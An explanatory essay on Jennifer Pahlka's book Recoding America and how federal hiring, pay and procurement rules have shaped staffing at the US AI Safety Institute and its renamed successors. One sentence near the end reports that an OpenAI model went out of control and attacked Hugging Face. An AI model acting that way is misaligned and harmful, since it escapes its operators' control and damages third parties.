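# Jennifer Pahlka's Recoding America and the staffing of government AI safety institutes

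## What Recoding America argues about government hiring and procurement

*Recoding America* is a 2023 book by Jennifer Pahlka about why US agencies so often fail to carry out the policies elected leaders enact. Pahlka founded Code for America, a nonprofit that brings technologists into public service, and served as deputy US chief technology officer in the Obama administration. In that role she helped found the US Digital Service, a White House unit of engineers and designers who work on other agencies' software.

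*Recoding America* is about state capacity, a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. One of its examples is HealthCare.gov, the insurance website that served eight people on its first day. Alec Stapp notes in his IFP review of the book, *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy* (2023), that thirty-four vendors had worked on the site under sixty contracts. Pahlka blames what software developers call the waterfall method, in which officials fix every requirement in advance, hand the list to a contractor and learn only at the end whether the product works. She would rather have a small team with real authority release a simple version, watch people use it and correct it. Such a team needs capable technologists, but Pahlka argues that the way agencies apply their hiring and procurement rules keeps these people out of government and wastes much of the time of those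 who get in.

### How an ordinary federal hire works

Most federal civilian jobs belong to the competitive service, in which an agency announces a vacancy to the public and then rates and ranks the applicants. In *Culture eats policy*, an essay that draws partly on the book, Pahlka (2023) describes one such vacancy. In 2014 Marina Nitze, the chief technology officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs, wanted to hire a web designer. The federal government had no job classification for web designers, so Nitze and the department's human resources (HR) staff reworked an IT posting and spent many hours getting it approved. Once it was posted, colleagues in the White House urged the best designers they knew to apply.

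HR took over from there. In the usual sequence, staff send every applicant a questionnaire that asks for a self-rating on each skill in the job description, and they eliminate anyone who doesn't return it. The top scorers, in effect those willing to call themselves a "master" of everything, go on to a résumé screen, where an HR generalist with no background in the field looks for the wording of the announcement. (In a 2024 interview, Statecraft's *How to Actually Implement a Policy*, Pahlka puts the résumé screen before the questionnaire.) HR then applies veterans' preference, a statutory advantage for former service members, to the remaining applicants. The hiring manager receives the resulting list of eligible candidates, called the certificate, and either selects someone or rejects the list and starts over.

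Nitze's first certificate came after a few months and listed no designers, not even beginners. Yadira Sanchez, who led a technology team at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, received one whose top candidate had pasted the announcement's bullet points into a résumé without changing the font. Pahlka reports that almost half of all open competitive announcements end without a hire. That figure alone doesn't show that the screen removes qualified people, since a manager might also reject a list because nobody suitable applied. For that claim, Pahlka relies on managers like Nitze and Sanchez, who knew of strong applicants whose names never appeared on the certificates.

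Pahlka says HR offices work this way because they receive so many applications and take fairness very literally. A vacancy can draw a thousand applicants, and staff believe they must treat each one identically. The quick way to do that is to use as little judgment as possible. An expert who judges one applicant a better programmer than another might be letting in bias, whereas a match between two strings of words is easy to defend.

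Agencies can fill some jobs, known as the excepted service, through shorter procedures outside the competitive sequence. They can also skip most of the rating and ranking when candidates are scarce or the need is critical, if the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring rules, grants them direct hire authority.

### The Jack Cable case

Pahlka repeatedly uses the example of Jack Cable, a security researcher. The Defense Digital Service, a technology team inside the Pentagon, ran contests called Hack the Pentagon, which paid outsiders to find flaws in the department's systems. Cable, then a 17-year-old high school student, won one of these contests against 600 other invited hackers by reporting 30 distinct vulnerabilities. He then said he would like to work at the Pentagon.

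*Fighting the Hiring Process Instead of Our Adversaries* (Brady, Carter and Ellsworth, 2019) is a first-hand account of what followed, written by three people on the hiring side. Hiring Cable took eight months and about 200 hours of staff time. His one-page résumé listed the programming tools he had used, such as Node.js and MongoDB. The job standard called for "computer-project assignments that required a wide range of knowledge of computer requirements", and reviewers twice found that he fell short of the grade he needed. After he expanded the résumé to five pages, a classification specialist placed him at grade 4 of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, which meant less than $16 an hour. The team sent HR a memo that matched his experience to the standard, but HR refused to accept it. Some of the Pentagon's most senior leaders ordered the hire only when a private employer was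 about to take him. HR then used the original one-page résumé to hire him at a reasonable rate, though still below the market.

Pahlka's retellings differ from this in one detail. In her version, an HR professional advised Cable to sell computers at Best Buy, an electronics chain, for a few years and then reapply. Brady and colleagues say the Best Buy line was the team's own joke. OPM's written standard for the next grade up accepted experience as a "computer sales representative", so a year in the shop would have qualified him. If they are right, the absurdity was in OPM's standard rather than in advice from HR.

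Two further points in the first-hand account matter for hiring AI experts. The team was trying to use direct hire authority but got stuck because somebody still had to certify that Cable was qualified for a grade. The dispute over procedure was also a dispute over pay, since the grade fixes the salary. A candidate who walks away from $16 an hour has in one sense turned down the pay, but a résumé reviewer set that pay through the grade.

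### The cascade of rigidity

Pahlka calls the underlying mechanism the cascade of rigidity. A law is flexible when Congress passes it, but each lower level of the hierarchy interprets it a little more cautiously and specifically, and by the time it reaches the person doing the work it has become a strict rule. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024) gives the example of the Federal Information Security Management Act, which offers some three hundred security controls from which a software team can choose those that fit its system. In practice, teams routinely have to implement all of them. Any one of the managers who sign off on a launch can stop it, but they seldom know which controls matter, and nobody wants to have approved skipping some if a breach follows.

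Pahlka describes civil servants as answerable to two systems. Congress holds them accountable for outcomes, in hearings that are humiliating but can't get a career official fired. Auditors, inspectors general and the agency itself hold them accountable for following process, and a bad finding can lose an official a promotion or worse. An HR specialist is therefore safe if they follow the procedure, even if the certificate they produce is useless.

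Pahlka insists most on the distinction between what the law requires and what agencies believe it requires. Many officials think it is illegal for data scientists to assess data scientists. The merit principles in federal law do not ban this, and OPM guidance quoted by Brady and colleagues calls the use of outside experts to rate applicants "entirely appropriate (and encouraged!)". Agencies also misapply veterans' preference, in Pahlka's view. The statute gives extra points to veterans who have passed an examination, but agencies apply the preference after a self-rating and a keyword search, before anyone has examined the applicants. Pahlka calls this practice "arguably illegal". It also hurts veterans, because managers learn to assume that no one on an all-veteran certificate can do the job, and they throw it out.

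Much of the problem can therefore be fixed without an act of Congress. OPM and the US Digital Service have already devised a process under existing law, the Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessment (SME-QA), in which practitioners in the relevant field assess applicants. The Cable case supports Pahlka here, since the same one-page résumé led to a hire once senior people wanted one. But the distinction has limits, because the sales-representative clause was a written standard and Pahlka also objects to actual statutes, including a 1949 law that still governs how agencies organize managerial jobs.

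### Buying software like sandbags

Pahlka makes a similar argument about procurement. In January 2024 she told a Senate committee about Jez Humble, an early recruit to 18F, an in-house technology team of the federal government (Pahlka, 2024, *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*). Humble wanted to buy cloud computing, where a customer rents capacity and pays for what it uses. The contracting officer needed to know how much he would use. Humble spent over two hours explaining that the advantage of the cloud was not having to know. The officer replied, "We put in an order for 100 sandbags, we get 100 sandbags." Humble eventually got his cloud services, but on worse terms and after far more work than a private firm would have faced. The government had hired an expert in the latest technology, but he spent most of his time there on administrative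 battles.

The second story from the book concerns the software for a new generation of GPS satellites. Raytheon, the Air Force's contractor, was years late and billions of dollars over budget, partly because of how data traveled between satellites and ground stations. A simple standard protocol would have worked, but the engineers were passing the data through a complicated piece of middleware called an enterprise service bus, translating it on the way in and out, and it arrived too slowly to be useful. The engineers knew this, but the contract required them to use the bus.

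Pahlka traces the requirement from the contract back through Air Force and Defense Department architecture documents to the Federal Enterprise Architecture, a 434-page document from 1999 that a council of federal information officers wrote in response to the Clinger-Cohen Act. The act requires each agency to have an information technology architecture but does not mention the bus. The 1999 document mentions it five times, always in charts and diagrams of components that could help systems work together. The illustration became a recommendation and then an obligation. People throughout the hierarchy attributed that obligation to Congress, and nobody ever removed the component.

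Staffing connects the arguments about hiring and procurement. Dozens of officials would have had to approve dropping the bus, and hardly any of them except the engineers could judge whether the system needed it. In *The how we need now*, Pahlka and Greenway (2025) argue more generally that an agency that does not understand software is bad at buying it, so even outsourcing depends on having competent people inside. They also cite Zachary Liscow of Yale, who found that one more state transportation employee per thousand people is associated with highway construction costs 26 percent lower per mile. This finding rests on more than anecdote, but it is a correlation about roads and offers little direct evidence about software.

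### What Pahlka says about AI

The book contains almost nothing about AI. According to Mark Mills in *'Recoding America' Review*, the term appears twice, both times to dismiss its relevance. Pahlka connected the book to AI in 2024, first in the Senate testimony and then in the September essay on the cascade.

In her testimony, Pahlka grants that the government cannot match the pay at a company like OpenAI, which was offering signing bonuses of $1 million, but she argues that many technologists will come for the mission. The Tech Talent Project, an organization that places digital professionals in government, had a backlog of leaders ready to serve, most of them stuck in hiring processes that could easily last nine months. Pahlka concludes that the government loses willing recruits to "arcane, cumbersome processes" rather than to lower pay. The backlog is weaker evidence about pay than it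 seems, because it includes only people who had already decided they could live with a federal salary.

By then, OPM was granting direct hire authority for several kinds of AI job. Pahlka acknowledged that this would remove "a bit of the red tape" but objected that it did not permit pooled hiring, in which several agencies can hire from the candidates approved in a single recruitment round. Agencies would still have to run a separate hiring action for each post.

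By September, Pahlka judged that the federal drive to recruit AI staff was falling short of expectations. Apart from pay and paperwork, she writes in the essay, one cause was that many agencies did not know what they would use AI for. They had outsourced so much that nobody inside understood their own operations. At California's unemployment agency, where Pahlka worked during the pandemic, none of the 5,000 staff understood how the computer systems fitted together. When someone asks officials in such a place what AI could do for them, they turn to their vendors and end up signing a new contract instead of hiring someone.

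Pahlka limits these arguments in two ways. First, the essay is "exclusively" about the government's own use of AI, and the testimony leaves the question of how far to constrain AI to AI safety experts. Second, million-dollar bonuses go to people who can develop and train models, but Pahlka says the government mostly needs people who can use them: product managers, service designers and data engineers. Such people are more numerous and cost less to hire. She kept this emphasis in Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government* (2025). When the economist Tyler Cowen asked her that March how government should prepare for artificial general intelligence, she talked about freeing benefits caseworkers from paperwork.

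The US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office that tests the most advanced AI models, falls outside both limits. It examines other organizations' models, and at least some of its staff presumably have to come from the small pool that the AI companies are bidding for. By its own terms, then, Pahlka's case for discounting pay doesn't apply to the institute. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) lists pay caps, slow hiring and rules on selling investments as the reasons the government is uncompetitive with industry for AI talent. Lack of demand is also a poor explanation here, because a testing office knows what it needs technical people for.

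The argument about hiring procedures seems to apply more readily to AI safety institutes. A generalist who couldn't assess Cable's résumé probably couldn't assess a list of machine-learning papers either. *Federal Hiring Dysfunction and the Self-Shrinking Skew* (2026), a law review article, argues that hiring dysfunction undermines the recruitment of technical staff for policy and regulatory work, which is closer to what such an institute does than running a benefits website.

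### Patronage, bias and politics

The hiring rules that Pahlka attacks are meant to prevent favoritism. For much of the nineteenth century, election winners gave government jobs to people they owed favors. The Pendleton Act of 1883 began the shift to hiring on merit. Keeping hiring managers and their friends in the profession out of early screening helps guard against a return to patronage, and against less deliberate bias.

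Pahlka accepts the aim but denies that the procedure serves it. The people who get through know the tricks of the federal résumé, usually because somebody inside has coached them, and Cable himself got in because powerful officials intervened. The process does provide a defense, since, in Pahlka's words, "no judgment can be questioned, because no judgment was used." This criticism of the keyword screen is hard to answer, but it does less to reassure anyone who worries about what different managers would do with more discretion.

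The complaint Pahlka hears most often is that many agency teams are not good enough to trust with discretion, so somebody has to constrain them. She told Statecraft that this reasoning has no stopping point, and that the answer to weak teams is to build better ones. Rebecca Tushnet, reviewing the book for Jotwell, thinks it gives too little weight to why policymakers write comprehensive rules. She argues that if a program launches when it works for 90 percent of people, the remaining 10 percent are likely to share some demographic trait, and historically nobody goes back to make it work for them.

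Pahlka wants to hold officials accountable for outcomes rather than process. Cowen objected that outcomes are slow and hard to measure, so accountability for them turns back into accountability for process, even in successful companies. Pahlka largely agreed that this happens in government. The problem is acute in hiring, because it may take years to see whether someone was a good hire, while the paperwork is available immediately.

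Other reviewers doubt that administrative habit is the main problem. Stapp, who admires the book, calls better implementation necessary but not sufficient. Agencies write defensive procedures partly because people sue them, and Congress has so many veto points that reforms seldom get as far as implementation. Mills says more bluntly that politics is the bigger obstacle.

Pahlka has had to deal with politics more directly since the book came out. In 2024 she called Schedule F, Donald Trump's plan to remove job protections from many civil servants, dangerous, but in the same answer she called the status quo intolerable and said firing should be easier. A year later, when the administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was at work across the agencies, she said she had long advocated a shock to the system, but that some of the cuts were falling in the wrong places and people with specialized knowledge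 would be very hard to get back. She now runs the Recoding America Fund, whose first priority is civil service reform. The fund had raised just under $40 million of an intended $120 million when she described it in a 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*. She warned in the interview that civil service reform could go wrong by producing massive turnover with every change of administration and a culture of fear among those who stay.

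## How the US AI Safety Institute and its successors have been staffed

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to carry out part of President Biden's executive order on AI. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of measurement scientists. The institute has since changed its name twice, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by the end of September 2026. Its core work, testing models that companies submit voluntarily, has stayed much the same.

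### The first hires

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as director in February 2024 and filled five more senior posts on April 16, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models. Axios reported that two of the other four came from elsewhere in the federal government and a third, Rob Reich, was on public service leave from Stanford. The institute had a leadership team within about five months, partly because it drew on people who were already in government or could go back to a university job.

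Raimondo did not say which hiring authority NIST had used for these posts. Most of what is known about the procedure comes from people who disliked the result. A month before the announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* (2024) cited two anonymous sources who said Raimondo had chosen Christiano directly, although the post was not political. One of them said NIST had rushed him through the hiring process without telling staff. Some NIST scientists were threatening to resign over his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritizes preventing an AI catastrophe. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that a quick hire "should be celebrated not frowned upon", since the executive order set aggressive deadlines. He also thought Raimondo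 should reconsider if the appointment really would drive away NIST's best scientists.

The sources opposed the appointment, so "rushed" may only mean fast. If their account is roughly right, Christiano's case resembles Jack Cable's at the Pentagon, because in both the hiring procedure stopped being an obstacle once someone powerful wanted the hire. But the scientists were complaining that a political superior had picked someone for his allegiances, which is what merit hiring exists to prevent. Nobody quoted in the story said Christiano couldn't do the job, and Kaushik called him "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

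For ordinary technical posts, the institute could avoid much of the procedure that Pahlka describes. In early 2024, an OPM memo introduced direct hire for AI jobs, which was to run through 2028 unless OPM ended it sooner (Government Executive, 2024). The memo also allowed temporary excepted service appointments, but FedScoop noted that these were only for supporting work such as workforce studies and onboarding, not for technical AI positions. NIST may also have relied on its own authority. *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job*, a Biden-era NIST notice copied on the job board federalgovernmentjobs.us, cites direct hire for "occupations for which NIST has a severe shortage of candidates", and CAISI's notices from 2026 repeat the phrase.

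Money was a harder constraint. Congress gave NIST up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal year 2024, but Janet Egan, Spencer Michaels and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security think the amount committed may have been closer to $6 million (*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, 2025). In March 2024 NIST asked for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025). Congress extended the old appropriations for the following year instead of passing new ones. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to agencies' computer systems, promised the institute a further $10 million in July 2024, but agencies usually have to repay such grants within five years. Egan and colleagues report that by November 2025 NIST had received almost 60 percent of the grant and repaid 20 percent, and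 that it was unclear whether the repayments were coming out of the original $10 million.

### The probationary scare of 2025

Kelly left in February 2025, a few weeks into the second Trump administration. Later that month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to fire all 497 of its probationary employees, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and research. Axios described the institute as "gutted".

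Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that "probationary" employees are new career civil servants, people who have moved between agencies and sometimes new managers. The term does not imply poor performance, but these employees are much easier to fire than other federal employees. On the first day of the administration, OPM sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider firing them. Virtually all the institute's staff were probationary, so the memo could have ended the institute.

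The mass firing did not happen. Axios reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees in early March, including 42 in the CHIPS offices and no technical staff. Axios did not identify the offices of the other 31, so the institute may have lost some support staff. Meanwhile, OPM revised its memo to say that it was not directing agencies to fire anyone, and by March 6 the Foundation for American Innovation had written that the threat "did not come to fruition".

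The obstacle was weak job protection and an administration willing to take advantage of it. The speed of hiring was not to blame, since someone who had spent nine months in the ordinary competitive process would also have been on probation. The institute was vulnerable because it was new. It had named its first director only a year earlier, so almost everyone there was a recent hire, and even veterans of other agencies could count as probationary after a transfer. Any new body that recruits quickly will go through a period in which nearly all its staff are easy to remove.

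This is awkward for Pahlka, who wants government to hire faster and also thinks firing should be easier. Easier firing is meant to help managers deal with poor performers, but in February 2025 the staff at risk were those with the least legal protection, regardless of performance. They were disproportionately young and working on recent priorities such as AI. Axios added that technical staff who lose a government job may not want to return, since private employers are keen to hire them.

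### Recruiting as CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, still gave CAISI seventeen tasks, including national security evaluations and the analysis of foreign models. In December NIST published a general call for AI experts, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, which offered federal jobs, guest researcher posts and collaborations with nonprofits. That month it also advertised for an AI research scientist in *Apply on USAJobs*, at a salary between $120,579 and $195,200.

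CAISI's vacancy notices show roughly how much of the old hiring procedure survives under direct hire. A 2026 notice on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, advertised positions for research engineers and scientists on the team that studies AI agent security. NIST would not rate or rank applicants or apply veterans' preference, and everyone who met the minimum qualifications would go forward to the hiring official. This removes the practice Pahlka criticizes of ranking applicants by how they rate themselves. Someone in the field also appears to have written the qualifications. For example, applicants could qualify with research in adversarial machine learning, which studies how to make AI systems fail.

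Other parts would be familiar to readers of *Recoding America*. The official title of CAISI's AI research scientist was "IT Specialist (AI)". Applicants for such posts needed "IT related" experience demonstrating four general competencies, including customer service. Human resources staff still decided from the résumé who was qualified, and they read only the first two pages. In earlier remarks quoted by Stanford Law School, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho praised OPM for allowing direct hire but said it was more than a year and a half late in meeting the requirements of the AI in Government Act. He warned that the "talent surge" could become a "talent blip" without a forecast of staffing needs and a proper job category for AI.

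Under the terms of two USAJOBS notices, one of them for the team that assesses frontier models, NIST could extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition, but it could also require a one-year trial period. At the end of the trial, the job lapses unless the employee receives written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". In early 2025, by contrast, new employees kept their jobs unless the government acted to remove them.

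### Directors and the White House

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* (2026) reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House had only then realized he had worked there. Anthropic was in a public fight with the administration at the time because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. In Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Commerce officials say that Burns was still in the onboarding process when the department decided to go in a different direction. The two accounts disagree about whether he had started the job. Neither mentions a problem with his qualifications, salary or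 paperwork, which suggests that the reason was political control.

One removal in the middle of a feud is weak evidence of a general policy. Still, it matters for recruitment, because the people best able to test frontier models have mostly learned how at the companies that build them. Egan and colleagues observe that designing evaluations takes the same expertise as the more lucrative work of training models. If a past job at the wrong company can disqualify someone, the already small pool of candidates shrinks further. Christiano and Burns had both worked at OpenAI and both faced objections about their associations, and the politicians in charge decided in favor of Christiano and against Burns.

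Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. On November 8, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center still had no permanent head. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running it on top of his main job.

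By then the center had its third name, which follows President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". Trump had also set up a Super Intelligence Force under four officials. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office, although the center formally reports to the NIST director. Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

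According to the same story, the center had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. But NIST lists recent guidance from CAISI on handling incidents during AI training, and a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance, open for comment until February 2027.

NIST updated the center's recruitment page, *Careers at CAISI*, on September 30, and in November the page still listed each of the six teams as "not hiring at this time". NIST gives no reason. Hiring procedure is an unlikely cause, because the center was using direct hire earlier in the year. A tight budget or the lack of a director would explain it better, though neither is confirmed.

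### Budget and pay, with the UK for comparison

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Egan and colleagues estimate that one expert on a $190,000 salary costs about $342,000 a year, including benefits and overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 29 people and leave nothing for computing or contractors. This is a rough ceiling, not a headcount, since many staff earn less and other accounts may cover some of them. Egan and colleagues want a center of 100 people with $59.2 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put the center into law, thinks it will need close to $100 million.

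The UK AI Security Institute has much more money than its American counterpart. Egan and colleagues put its initial funding at about $134 million and its fiscal 2026 budget at $88 million, which fits the Associated Press's estimate that the American center gets about an eighth as much. The UK could pay for all of their proposed 100-person center and have almost $29 million left. The European Union's AI Office employs more than 100 experts and started with about $54 million, but that was a one-off investment, while the British funding is continuing. These figures make it hard to argue that governments can't fund this kind of work, but they don't show whether Britain has better hiring rules, because an institute with eight times the money could recruit more people under the same rules.

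A bigger appropriation would create more posts at NIST but would not by itself close the pay gap with AI companies, because federal pay caps limit what NIST can offer for each one. The best-paid job in NIST's 2025 budget request for AI evaluation had a salary of $164,000, while in November 2025 OpenAI was offering between $200,000 and $370,000, plus equity, for a role on its evaluation team. CAISI's December vacancy offered up to $195,200, just below the bottom of OpenAI's range. A junior researcher might therefore give up fairly little in salary to work for the government, but a senior one would give up nearly half, as well as the equity, which at a fast-growing AI company may be worth more than the salary.

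Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. His answer was to attract talented people for "tours of duty", which he said also requires resources.

### Competence or willingness

Hardly anyone in this debate cites Pahlka. Egan and colleagues don't cite her in their case for CAISI's funding and recruitment, and neither did Kratsios in the testimony FedScoop reported. Ho's argument is the closest to hers because he also blames the structure of federal hiring, but he reached it independently. The others are mainly concerned with money and salaries, which Pahlka tends to play down, so their complaints shouldn't count as support for her thesis.

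Some people who worry about AI risk think the US government lacks the will to restrain AI companies, not the competence, and that better hiring would not change this. Much in the center's history since 2025 supports their view. Better résumé screening would not have kept Burns in his job or persuaded Congress to raise the budget.

But a government can be willing in some respects and not in others, which the objection overlooks. Biden's White House wanted the institute, and Congress declined to pay for its expansion. Kratsios, speaking for a president who favors a light touch, says CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", and members of both parties on the House science committee agree. The administration has also set goals for the center. NIST's careers page describes the seventeen tasks as "as important as ever" and, directly below, lists the teams that aren't hiring. Judged by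 those goals, the center has a state capacity problem, even though the cause is mostly political and financial.

Political will can also change faster than the government can hire. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obernolte cited the incident the same week as proof that CAISI's mission was urgent. If a worse incident convinced Congress to act, the government would immediately need people who could test models. In 2024 the institute took five months to assemble its senior team, even with a cabinet secretary pushing. That is a good reason to hire before political demand arrives. It lends less support to Pahlka's diagnosis, since direct-hire authority had already removed the worst of the hiring procedure and the center still ended up with no vacancies to fill.

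## Proposed changes to federal hiring rules and pay for AI experts

Most proposals for bringing more AI experts into government are meant to either improve how agencies choose among applicants or raise what they can pay. The argument for changing selection starts with figures on ordinary competitive hiring.

### Failed searches and slow ones

*Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*, a rebuilding.tech brief by Sophia Brown-Heidenreich and Remco Zwetsloot, reports that HR generalists with no background in the field judge the applicants for 90 percent of open positions. It also reports that only 51 percent of jobs posted on USAJOBS lead to a hire, which fits Pahlka's estimate. Zwetsloot runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a fellowship organization that helps technologists enter government, and Brown-Heidenreich used to work there, so both have a professional stake in the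 subject.

The failure rate for federal job searches is clearly not half everywhere. *Describing Candidate Assessments and Hiring Outcomes at DOI* (2023), by a federal research team called the Office of Evaluation Sciences, examined 1,154 hiring actions at the Department of the Interior from 2020 to 2022. Managers made at least one offer in 69 percent of them, though some offers presumably fell through and the jobs were ones such as park ranger and hydrologist.

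Estimates of how long federal hiring takes differ mainly because they measure different things. *Can agencies improve hiring by letting current feds in on the process* (Federal Times, 2019) gives an average of just over 100 days for federal jobs in general, a figure from 2018 congressional testimony. According to the rebuilding.tech brief, agencies "often" take six to nine months to fill critical technical roles, so that range describes common slow cases, not an average. Security clearances can add to the wait. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the Institute for Law & AI, puts a Secret clearance at several months and the highest clearances at six months to over a year. Much smaller figures, such as 16 or 37 days, usually cover only the last stage, in which the manager receives a certificate of eligible candidates and chooses one.

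### How SME-QA works

The best-tested alternative to screening by generalists is SME-QA, which the US Digital Service and OPM piloted in spring 2019. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot* (2019), an agency picks about eight of its own practitioners who do the job or manage people who do. They spend two days with HR listing the job's tasks, defining the skills it requires and writing two sets of interview questions. HR then posts a short announcement in plain language. In the pilots, the announcement closed at midnight on the day the hundredth application arrived.

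The practitioners read two or three pages of each résumé and pass or fail it, and a third reader breaks ties. Applicants who pass get a phone interview about the breadth of their knowledge, and those who pass that get a second one about its depth. HR checks that every rejection cites a specific missing skill but leaves the technical judgment to the experts. HR applies veterans' preference only after these steps, then sorts the remaining applicants into categories and issues the certificate. This order addresses Pahlka's objection that agencies usually apply the preference before anyone has examined the applicants.

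None of this needed a new law. Stephanie Grosser, who worked on the pilots for the US Digital Service, told Government Executive (2019) that if you describe the process to federal HR staff, "they think it's against the law and that they'll get fired". Even in the pilots, which OPM had agreed to in writing, one HR specialist wanted to re-evaluate every veteran the experts had rejected, and OPM had to reassure the specialist that the experts' notes were enough. This is good evidence for Pahlka's distinction between what the law requires and what agencies believe it requires.

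### What the pilots found

Both pilots hired IT staff at grade 13. The Department of Health and Human Services wanted up to ten specialists in four sub-roles, and the Interior Department's National Park Service wanted up to seven system administrators. The U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) compares the pilots with earlier searches.

| | Health and Human Services | Interior |
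|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 164 | 224 |
| Passed résumé review | 103 | 78 |
| Passed first interview | 54 | 38 |
| Qualified after both interviews | 36 | 25 |
| Selected | 7 | 13 |
| Selected in earlier searches | 3 of 124 qualified | 0 of 73 qualified |

At Interior, managers selected 13 of the 25 people on the new certificate, or 52 percent, after selecting none of the 73 on the old one. The rebuilding.tech brief misdescribes this as a rise from 0 to 52 percent in the share of qualified applicants reaching hiring managers. At Health and Human Services, the share selected rose from about 2 percent to 19 percent. Part of any such increase comes from the stricter screen, which leaves fewer people on the certificate, but the number of people selected also rose in both departments.

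The brief also says that Interior cut its average selection time from 45 to 16 days, which it calls a 63 percent reduction in hiring time. U.S. Digital Service's *Changing how the government hires technical talent* defines the measure more narrowly, as the days needed to select a candidate. In the final report, managers in the pilots made their first selections 11 to 16 days after getting the certificate, against a government-wide average of 37. That report does not include a 45-day baseline, and Interior's one comparable earlier search ended without a selection, so it had no selection time to compare. Producing the new certificate took two and a half months at Interior and three and a half at Health and Human Services, so Interior needed about three months from posting to first selection.

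The pilots had no control group, and several things made a good result likely whatever the method. The US Digital Service chose agencies whose earlier certificates had failed, so the next attempt was likely to go better anyway. Its own staff managed the process, its administrator advertised the jobs to about 500,000 Twitter followers, and it asked the agencies to lend their best experts. The pilots do show that agencies can run expert assessments under existing law and fill posts that way.

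In the pilots, the team hired two HR specialists to review all 388 résumés using the experts' criteria. Their decisions differed from the experts' and varied widely from each other's. So giving generalists the experts' criteria doesn't seem to be enough, as Pahlka would predict. But the experts weren't reliable at judging résumés either. They needed a tie-breaker for 27 percent of résumés at Health and Human Services and 20 percent at Interior, and only about a third of the applicants whose résumés they passed got through both interviews. The interviews seem to matter at least as much as who reads the résumés.

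Results from wider use are less encouraging. Interior began using expert panels regularly in 2021, after an executive order directed agencies to stop relying on self-assessment. In Office of Evaluation Sciences data, 62 percent of searches with expert panels ended in an offer, compared with 72 percent of those with self-assessment. The panels took 27 days to produce a certificate instead of 12, and managers did not choose significantly faster afterward. Interior picked the method for each vacancy, so the panels may have had the harder jobs, and some panels may have read résumés without interviewing anyone. The evaluators rule out causal conclusions and suggest a randomized study, but the data still give some reason to doubt that the pilot results would hold across government.

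The same data are relevant to the worry that more judgment in hiring lets in more bias. Under expert panels, the share of non-white or Hispanic applicants fell by ten percentage points between application and selection, compared with four points under self-assessment. The share of women rose by eight points. Most of the ten-point fall came after the panels had finished, when managers chose from the certificate.

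### One vacancy filled three ways

If the center wanted to hire an engineer through ordinary competition to build evaluations of frontier models, applicants would rate themselves and a generalist would then screen their résumés. The manager would receive a certificate of eligible candidates 12 days after the posting closed, at Interior's average speed for self-assessment, and would choose someone about five weeks later. That is quick, but the manager would have to start again if no one on the certificate could do the work.

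With direct hire, HR would check applicants' minimum qualifications and send everyone who passes to a hiring official who probably knows the field. That check is the weak point, because it held up Jack Cable. A hiring official who receives a hundred résumés would also need time to read them.

A full round of subject matter expert qualification assessments (SME-QA) would be very expensive for a single post. U.S. Digital Service's *Round One Pilots* gives the average effort as 57.5 hours for each of eight experts and 115 hours for each of two HR specialists, or 690 hours in all. It estimates a cost of $6,692 per hire for a round that makes five hires, or roughly $33,500 per round, compared with the federal benchmark of $10,561 for one outside hire. A center that can afford a few dozen people can't easily lend eight of them to fill one vacancy.

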